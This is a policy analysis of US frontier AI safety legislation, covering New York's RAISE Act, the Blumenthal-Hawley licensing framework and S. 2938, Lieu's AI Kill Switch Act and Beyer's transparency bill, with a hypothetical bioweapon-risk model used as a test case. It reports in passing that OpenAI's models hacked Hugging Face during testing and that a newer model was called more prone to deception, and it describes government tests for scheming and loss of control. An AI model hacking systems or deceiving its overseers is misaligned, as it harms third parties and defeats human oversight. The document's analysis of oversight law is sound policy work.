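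The filing requirement is a little like licensing, in that a company may not operate without filing, but the act gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs, and DIGIT must hold a hearing before it imposes the penalty. A large AI company could easily afford that, so bad publicity probably matters more. DIGIT will publish a list of registered companies, which makes an absence easy to notice.

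### The test case under the final law

Suppose the invented company releases its model in early 2027. Its $600 million in revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must register, publish a framework and, at release, publish a summary of its biological weapons tests and their results.

Under the act as passed, the company could not have released the model unless its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under Hochul's version, it may release the model on schedule unless its own framework prohibits it. If the company breaks a promise in its framework, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million instead of $10 million.

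The company's argument that its model only repeats what is in libraries is also stronger now, because the final law excludes such information and the original did not. The test result is still not a reportable incident. With $400 million in revenue, the company would avoid registration and the duty to publish its test results.

The change benefits the public somewhat, because the original act did not require the company to publish its test results. Under the final law, the state can read a summary of the danger but has little power to act on it. California is in almost the same position, except that New York requires registration and can impose a larger fine for a second violation.

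### Two governors, two methods

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, asked a group of experts for evidence, and signed a different bill a year later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act six months after it passed, on condition that the legislature replace it. Both states ended up with laws that rely on disclosure and let companies decide whether to release a model.

Hochul and Newsom acted differently partly because their powers differ. Once California's legislature passes a bill, the governor has to accept or reject its text. Hochul could sign the RAISE Act, take credit for it, and still get rid of the parts she disliked. This also helped the sponsors, because they could bargain while she still needed their agreement. After Newsom's veto, Wiener could only bargain over his next bill.

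Newsom's method was slower but more open. He gave his reasons publicly in his veto message, and his working group published its findings, which legislators and lobbyists then used in arguing over SB 53. Hochul's redraft became public only because people leaked it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memo, in which she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." That is a fair criticism of the phrase "unreasonable risk." But she responded by dropping the standard, and the final law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

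After the law was finished, Hochul turned to experts, launching the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in November 2026. The center will test advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, but the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. That limits its value for the test case, where only people inside the company know about the danger until the release.

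### Did California's law make agreement easier?

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Hochul as saying that New York had created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." Her claim fits what some in the industry had asked for. During the negotiations, Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, said that if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, "we've just created a national standard." AI companies and start-ups had also urged Hochul to follow California's SB 53, according to Axios. After the signing, Danny Tobey, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, described the two laws as "bicoastal pillars" of a possible national standard in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. His comment is weaker evidence of what developers wanted because he is a lawyer.

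A wish for one standard doesn't explain why that standard had to be the lighter one. Companies that wanted uniformity above all could have followed New York's stricter rules everywhere. Leading the Future objected to state rules more broadly, calling the RAISE Act part of a "patchwork" that would slow American progress. The final law Hochul signed isn't uniform either. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls it "another unique state standard," mainly because of the 72-hour deadline.

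SB 53 probably made it easier for Hochul to approve the RAISE Act, since she could sign a law that required the largest companies to do little beyond what they were already doing in California. But the sponsors became harder to win over, because a plain copy of SB 53 would have added so little that they were prepared to risk a veto. The bargaining also began from California's text, so Bores and Gounardes spent December trying to add to it, when they might otherwise have been defending their own.

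## Permission before release: Richard Blumenthal's hearings and licensing proposals

The laws California and New York enacted let a company that builds a dangerous model decide whether to release it. In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal body that would license the developers of the most capable models. Neither Wiener nor Bores proposed anything as strict in his bills. Blumenthal's proposal never became a bill, and the bill he and Josh Hawley introduced two years later is milder.

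### How Blumenthal came to AI

Blumenthal was Connecticut's attorney general from 1991 to 2011 and became known for suing large companies. He was among the state attorneys general who sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s and Microsoft in 1998. In 2008, he and Roy Cooper, then North Carolina's attorney general, led a group of states that got MySpace and Facebook to agree to new protections for minors.

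In October 2021, Blumenthal chaired the Senate hearing at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, described the company's own research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls. A few months later, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

In 2023, Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley, its senior Republican, was also a former state attorney general who disliked large technology companies. At their first AI hearing, Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and had a duty to act on AI before the threats became real. This reasoning favors licensing, because a license requires a check in advance.

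Blumenthal was at first more worried about job losses than catastrophe. He read a line from a 2015 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, back to Altman. It called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, though the essay was about extinction, and called job losses his own biggest nightmare.

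### The 2023 hearings

Blumenthal opened the May 16, 2023 hearing by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, in a voice that software had cloned from his Senate speeches. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender.

Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create a new biological agent. He did not want the rules to burden small companies or open-source developers.

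The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and rely mostly on existing agencies.

Both senators had doubts about an agency. Blumenthal warned that companies would outmaneuver a regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley said that agencies tend to end up serving the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue.

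The July 25 hearing focused more on catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified that AI tools could already supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon. He expected them to be able to supply the rest within two or three years if nobody intervened. He urged that new models be required to pass a series of safety tests, some run by outsiders and government experts, before the public could use them. But he conceded that the science of testing was at an early stage and asked Congress to fund it.

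Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, supported licenses for organizations and people, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a leading AI textbook, emphasized what should happen after a failure. He wanted the law to force a company to withdraw a system that broke certain rules, for instance by copying itself or helping terrorists build a biological weapon. He said that not knowing how to prevent this was no excuse. Blumenthal told the July hearing that he had come to believe the country needed a regulatory agency that would also fund research into countermeasures.

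By the third hearing, on September 12, Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework. The Verge Today's *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end* reports that he hoped for licensing rules and planned more hearings so that colleagues could learn the subject and legislate faster. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, welcomed the framework and called licensing indispensable in some high-risk situations, though not a solution to every problem. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and noted that developers in other countries could also build powerful models. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against half measures such as transparency and ethics principles, which he thought companies could adopt without changing much.

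AI companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft supported it in some form, Anthropic asked for mandatory tests, and IBM and Nvidia opposed it or were skeptical. The hearings put these positions on the public record, unlike the nine AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held that year. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticize Schumer for keeping out the public and the press, and partly blame the secrecy for the Senate's failure to pass anything.

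### The framework of September 2023

The framework is a short outline. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists its five parts:

- a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body
- legal accountability for harm
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection for consumers and children

The first part would require companies to register with the new body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a developer would need working programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, handling data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

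The second part would let the oversight body and private citizens take companies to court, which addressed the objection Hawley raised in May. It would also make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. The remaining parts dealt with exports to China and Russia, disclosure about models' training data and limits, labels for AI-generated content, and stricter rules for products that children use.

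The outline attached the license to the company's procedures and left open the central question of whether the oversight body could refuse a particular model from a company with good procedures. It also set no computing threshold. A bill would have had to settle both points, and Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced one that did.

### OpenAI's change of position

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the new Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, and for relief from state AI laws. That May, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses.

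He could have reconciled the two positions by arguing that no model had reached the level of capability above which he had proposed licensing, but the simpler explanation is politics. In 2023, offering to accept regulation pleased senators and carried little risk, because no bill was close to passing. By 2025, the president opposed new rules, and Chinese competition had become the industry's main argument against them. By the fall of 2026, several AI executives were calling for regulation again, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, after a summer in which their own models had hacked other companies.

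### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. FedScoop noted that they proposed a federal testing program while President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no revenue or cost threshold. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce, so a small firm that heavily reworked someone else's open model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

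The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has secure facilities, supercomputers and staff with security clearances. The program would offer classified tests of advanced models, including attempts to break their safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers. Testers would look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge.

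The definition of loss of control includes any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, so it would cover a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answers short. The list of incidents also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, which suggests that Blumenthal was still worried about jobs.

Every covered developer must participate in the program and give the department the materials it asks for, which may include code, training data and model weights. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying with these duties, and a violation costs at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights.

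The department must also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. Since the program may take 90 days to start, the first plan could be based on as little as nine months of testing. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and suggest ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The program must also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, roughly AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and escape human control. The bill lists nationalization as an option. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

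### Is it a license?

S. 2938 asks the department to recommend a licensing system but does not create one. A license in the strict sense is a permission that a public body can refuse, and the bill has no application, no standard for a model to meet, and no official decision on whether to allow a release. A company that has taken part in the program and handed over everything requested may release its model even if the department's testers think the model would help start a pandemic.

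Some descriptions make the bill sound stricter than it may be. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would force developers to submit their models for government testing before release. That is a fair reading of the duty to "participate", but the bill never defines the word. It could mean completing a full evaluation, in which case the department could delay a release by working slowly, because the bill sets no deadline for it. Or a company might only have to sign up and answer requests, and could then release its model before the tests were finished.

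*Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security rules, reached a similar view. It found that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but called requiring information from them under threat of fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The prediction is plausible, since the bill orders the department to draft the next step.

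S. 2938 would create a compulsory disclosure program that could delay a release until the company cooperates. The 2023 framework proposed stricter requirements, at least in principle.

### The test case under S. 2938

The hypothetical company trained its model with twice the threshold amount of computing, so the bill covers it. The bill would still cover the company if its revenue were $400 million instead of $600 million.

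Suppose a company already knows that its model gives substantial help toward making a biological weapon. It doesn't have to volunteer this, but the department can ask for its test records and the model's weights. If the department did so, ran its own tests during the six weeks before the release, and found the same danger, it would send the company a formal report on the risk and recommend safeguards. The company could still release the model on schedule without changing anything.

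S. 2938 penalizes only companies that don't cooperate. If this company released its model while withholding the weights, 30 days of violation would cost it at least $30 million, or 5 percent of its revenue last year, and a full year would cost at least $365 million. These fines are far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but their purpose is to protect the government's access to information, not to keep a dangerous model off the market.

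The public might learn nothing from the federal testing, because it is classified. But S. 2938 does not displace state law, so the company would still have to publish a summary of its results under California law. The federal experts would understand the danger better than any state official could, but they could not stop the release either.

Under a true license, the company could not release the model until it had convinced the licensing body that its safeguards work.

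### The argument over licensing

Licensing makes most sense if some releases cannot be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and a penalty imposed after a biological attack cannot reverse the deaths. The evidence that models could contribute to such an attack is stronger than it was in 2023 but still indirect. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on users who tried to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. These attempts are evidence that people want this help, but not that the models can give it.

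The opposite objection is that a check at release comes too late. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, when no customer was involved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a favorable analysis of S. 2938 titled *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Its main domestic criticism is that the bill does not require disclosure before training or internal use. The department could still request information before a release, but officials would have to know what to ask for. A licensing system could also cover training, but it would put officials inside a company's research.

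Licensing also assumes that developers will not judge their own models strictly enough. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Opponents of licensing can accept this and still prefer lawsuits, which punish bad judgment without holding up good products. Hawley himself has leaned that way. In the fall of 2026, he and Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other senator, announced a bill that would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay for the damage, but only if the executive expects to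 be caught and convicted, so the 2023 framework sensibly asked for both a license and liability.

The harder problem for an agency is telling a safe model from a dangerous one. Blumenthal raised this himself in May 2023, and Amodei's admission about the state of testing strengthened the concern. An agency that cannot test properly will either block harmless models or approve dangerous ones, and its approval may reassure people who ought to be worried. S. 2938 provides no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News, although AI laboratories pay researchers far more than the government does. The bill partly addresses the testing problem by using the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, which have information about nuclear and biological threats that AI companies are not allowed to see. It also calls for collecting test results before writing standards, which is reasonable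 but leaves no licensing requirement in the meantime.

Thresholds also become outdated. A rule that covers models above 10^26 operations will miss a later model that reaches the same ability with less computing. S. 2938 handles this badly because a new definition proposed by the energy secretary takes effect only if Congress approves it in a joint resolution that becomes law, which is as hard as passing any other bill. Supporters can answer that the threshold only decides which models must be tested, and that the tests themselves measure ability, as Altman had wanted. But a capable model below the threshold would still not have to be tested.

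Critics also suspect that licensing favors the companies that ask for it. Applications and evaluations cost OpenAI little relative to its revenue, but they might put a newcomer out of business, and a regulator that needs technical advice will tend to get it from the largest firms. Hawley attacked AI executives in September 2026 for seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in drafting the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he told a Senate hearing, according to MeriTalk. Defenders of licensing usually reply that only rich companies can train a model of this size. That is mostly true of the models covered by SB 53, which has a revenue threshold, but less so for S. 2938, which also covers those who modify such models. However, OpenAI's opposition in 2025 is hard to explain if it expected a license to protect it from competitors.

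A license also gives power to whoever runs the government. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained about the Trump administration's handling of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) called that handling "haphazard". The White House's review before release was voluntary, and the senators still found its standards opaque. An administration that could refuse a license might use that power against a company it disliked. Published criteria and a right to go to court would reduce this danger, but they would also slow the agency down, perhaps for months, in a field where companies release new models several times a year.

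The case for some check before release is good, but in 2023 nobody was close to being able to carry one out. S. 2938 is a defensible way to build that ability. Its weakness is that it gives the department no emergency power in the meantime, even over a model the department's own testers consider catastrophic.

### The bill since 2025

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Earlier that September, the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

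Parts of S. 2938 also appear in Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which has a title called "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems". According to the table of contents in the text from her office, two of that title's three sections have the same headings as the central sections of S. 2938, on the duty to participate and on the evaluation program. Blackburn describes her draft as establishing "one rulebook for AI" in answer to Trump's call for national standards. This is a mixed result for Blumenthal, because a single federal rulebook could displace the state laws that S. 2938 leaves alone.

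After the Hugging Face breach, Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9, 2026, requesting records of the incident and accusing OpenAI of restricting an independent audit of it. He also wrote that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" of the kind his bill would require. That overstates the bill, S. 2938, which tells the department to arrange independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

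Blumenthal and Hawley then pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled the House would not act before a six-week recess. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, no longer looked extreme next to other proposals in Congress. Other senators were discussing a power that it lacks. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send in government auditors. According to a Reuters report reposted as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were also considering a way for the government to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan's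 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) notes that the draft would also override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

S. 2938 will expire with the current Congress in January 2027. If Blumenthal and Hawley reintroduce it, the Senate will be friendlier to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56 to 44 Senate majority in November. Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Her framework calls for federal safety standards and independent audits before a release to verify that the developer meets them, according to MeriTalk's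 *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That is closer to a license than what S. 2938 proposes, though private auditors would do part of the checking.

Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four from Republicans, and then Trump's signature. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree about licensing. One proposal would give AI companies a federal charter like the ones banks have, while others would only set technical standards.

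Blumenthal is due to chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can issue subpoenas. From January he could try to compel OpenAI to produce the documents he could only request in September. His first warnings went to technology companies that had given money for Trump's White House ballroom. The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records* reports that on November 5 he told them to hand over records or face possible subpoenas.

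Blumenthal has persisted with AI legislation for more than three years, but there is little sign that it has hurt him politically. He does not face voters again until 2028, and the industry has little reason to spend money against him over a bill that no committee has taken up.

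## Commissions and disclosure standards: Ted Lieu and Don Beyer in the House

Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer began more cautiously than Blumenthal. Both thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but neither asked Congress to write detailed rules for it in 2023. Lieu proposed a commission to study the subject first, and Beyer proposed that an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), decide what developers must disclose.

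This approach is attractive because experts can correct a bad rule much faster than Congress can amend a law. But it causes delay, and Congress can also use a commission to appear to be addressing a problem when it isn't.

### Lieu's first bills

Lieu represents part of coastal Los Angeles County and has a computer science degree from Stanford. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he wrote in the New York Times that unregulated AI frightened him and called for a federal agency to regulate it. He wanted a commission first because he thought Congress would need help designing the agency. The same month, he introduced a resolution about AI that ChatGPT had written at his request.

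Lieu introduced the National AI Commission Act in June 2023, with the Republican Ken Buck among its cosponsors. The commission would have had 20 members, half chosen by each party, from fields such as computer science, industry, labor and national security. They would have reviewed how the government oversees AI, proposed any new agency they thought necessary, and drafted rules that grow stricter with the risk. They would have delivered their final report about a year after starting, and Congress would still have had to enact its recommendations.

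Lieu and Beyer also worked together on a narrower bill in April 2023, with Buck and Senator Ed Markey. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. Pentagon policy already required a human decision, so the bill would mainly have stopped a later administration from dropping that policy. The bill did not pass, but Congress included a statement of the same principle in its defense policy act for 2025. Although the bill addressed the risk of nuclear catastrophe, it was not a frontier safety bill because it placed no duties on AI developers.

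The commission bill died in committee, but the House studied some of the issues itself. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a task force of 24 members from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Lieu was co-chair. Its report that December made 89 recommendations and favored an incremental approach through existing agencies. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that such groups had not moved bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. By 2025, the main disagreements in Congress were over whether to regulate AI developers at all and whether to override state laws, and another study was unlikely to settle either question.

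### From a commission to a shutdown order

Lieu's 2026 bills are more ambitious. In April, he and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

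The Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but Lieu's bill would also let the government order a shutdown. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations.

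The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

The invented company from the test case would probably escape too. Its model cost $150 million in computing, above the bill's $100 million threshold. But the company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and the new model has not earned anything yet. The company's $600 million in revenue came from older products. Unless regulators treated the new model as part of an existing system, the government could not order a shutdown until long after the release.

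Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he was saying that he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast reports that he also asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states. A federal minimum may be good policy, but it would not give companies the single standard they have been asking for, since any state could still add stricter rules.

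### Beyer's disclosure bill

Beyer was a car dealer, Virginia's lieutenant governor and an ambassador before he entered the House in 2015. He took up machine learning in his seventies. Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023) describes him as studying part-time for a master's degree in the subject at George Mason University, partly to inform his work in Congress. He was also vice chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus.

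Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. After it expired, he introduced a new version in March 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Sara Jacobs. The table compares the 2023 and 2026 bills.

| Subject | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | High performance at tasks that pose serious risks, plus over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | Any one of these: high performance at risky tasks, over 10 million monthly users or downloads, or over 10^26 operations |
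| Contents of the rules | FTC must consider a list of disclosures | FTC must include a list of disclosures |
| Weapons | Answers on biological or chemical synthesis | Answers on biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Open-source models | FTC considers special rules | Fully open-source models exempt |
| Copyright | Findings on lawsuits; information to help owners enforce their rights | Not mentioned |
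| New money for the FTC | $10 million, then $3 million a year | None |

In the new version, Beyer raised the user threshold more than 300-fold, which exempts small companies, and made the listed disclosures mandatory. The bill also gives the FTC more work than the first version did but authorizes no money for it.

Under the 2026 bill, the FTC would have a year to write its rules, which would take effect 90 days later. A developer would have to summarize its training data and describe its model's intended purposes, foreseen risks and computing power. It would also have to report how the model performs on standard benchmarks and handles questions on subjects such as weapons, cybersecurity and medicine. The developer could put all this in a system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model. The FTC would decide which information the public gets and which stays with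 the agency.

The bill does not require developers to run particular tests, adopt a safety framework or report incidents. Beyer argues for it mostly on the basis of everyday harms. In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), he says people should be able to judge whether to trust a model, and gives faulty medical decisions and rejected housing or loan applications as examples. The bill's computing threshold and weapons disclosures make it a frontier safety bill, but it also covers subjects other than catastrophe.

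### The test case under Beyer's bill

The company trained its model with 2 x 10^26 operations, so Beyer's bill covers the company regardless of its revenue. This example assumes that the FTC's rules are already in force when the company prepares to release the model.

The benchmark rule might not cover the company's finding about biological weapons, because the rule concerns "public or industry standard benchmarks" and the company could have used its own test. The duty to describe foreseen risks is more useful, since the company can hardly claim it did not foresee a danger it had measured. How much the company must disclose would depend on the FTC's rules.

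Beyer's bill would let a company redact required disclosures when necessary for public safety or national security. Withholding dangerous instructions from the public is sensible, but the bill also allows redactions in what the company sends to the FTC. The company would have to briefly justify each redaction but, unlike under SB 53, would not have to keep the full text for five years.

The company may release the model on schedule. If it publishes nothing, the FTC can seek a fine of roughly $50,000 per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a month without publishing might cost the company about $1.5 million. That is more than SB 53's maximum for one violation but still trivial for a company of this size.

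The exemption for open-source models is the worst flaw in Beyer's bill. A company that made its model fully open source would owe no disclosure, even though this is the hardest kind of release to undo. The bill does not define "fully open-source", so a company that published only the weights might not qualify. California's and New York's disclosure rules would still apply in either case, because the bill does not override state law.

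### The argument over disclosure

In *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he wanted to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" law and the "Wild West". He said he had consulted the companies to "minimize objections" and did not want them to give away their "secret sauce". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that disclosure makes companies compete to build safer models. Disclosure has this effect only if customers or officials read the disclosures and act on them, which is more likely for a model's weakness in medicine than for its usefulness to terrorists.

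Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said companies might be wary of the agency's rulemaking when people accuse it of being politicized. Leaving the details to an expert body has this drawback because the president appoints the experts. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, said the bill seemed designed to create "further avenues for litigation" against AI. His objection fits the 2023 version better, since that version set out to help copyright owners enforce their rights. But a summary of training data would still help anyone who suspects a developer copied their work, which is probably one reason the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the new bill.

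### Are Lieu and Beyer champions?

The failure of their bills does not disqualify Lieu and Beyer as champions of AI safety. House members in the minority rarely pass anything, and both men wrote new bills after their first ones expired. But there is no evidence that this work hurt either of them politically.

Since July 2026, Lieu has had a stronger claim than Beyer to being a champion of AI safety, because the industry has reason to fight a bill that would allow a company's main product to be shut down. Sponsoring it does not seem to have hurt him so far. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, by acclamation on November 18. He will have more influence in the new Congress, and fighting his party's donors or committee chairs for the bill would settle his claim.

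Beyer is further from the standard. He designed his bill to draw as few objections from companies as possible, which is a reasonable way to pass a law but carries little political risk. In October 2025, more than two years after he started working on AI bills, he endorsed a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. None of his bills contains such a ban. In the comment that Transformer quoted, he said only that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger", and did not himself ask for a ban.

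In November 2026, Beyer became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence community to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions. A congressional caucus has no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to answer.

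### The Jeffries commission

In late 2025, Jeffries set up another group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Its members are all Democrats: Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Josh Gottheimer and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, and Zoe Lofgren of California. Pallone and Lofgren are the senior Democrats on the two committees that handle much of the House's AI legislation. Jeffries asked the commission, which cannot write law or compel testimony, to build the party's expertise by working with companies, other interested groups and the relevant committees.

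The commission's clearest public act was to reject the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have imposed duties on large frontier developers and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The commission's co-chairs said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They offered no comparable draft, although Lieu says he is now writing a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

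The Lever, an investigative news outlet, criticized the commission's membership before the election. As quoted by Common Dreams, it reported that the group was full of Democrats who had received "outsized financial support" from super PACs, executives and investors with links to AI, and said the money seemed intended to shape the party's policy. Common Dreams quotes no reply from any of the five.

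The charge is complicated because the money comes from donors who want different things. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate endorsed Gottheimer but gave him no money. Foushee received help from the rival network, which Anthropic funds and which favors safety rules. Congress may regulate Anthropic too, so the conflict of interest remains. But the commission also rejected a draft that two technology trade groups supported, which is some evidence that donors had not captured it.

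More than 50 advocacy groups raised the same concern with Jeffries and Schumer after the election. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups asked for committee chairs who would support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. Neither leader had commented.

### What House Democrats plan for 2027

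Democrats sounded urgent about AI before the election. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) covers his September 13 interview. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of it, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. They risked little by asking, since Johnson controlled the floor and was not going to agree. Jeffries is due to become speaker on January 3, 2027, with at least 259 Democrats in the House.

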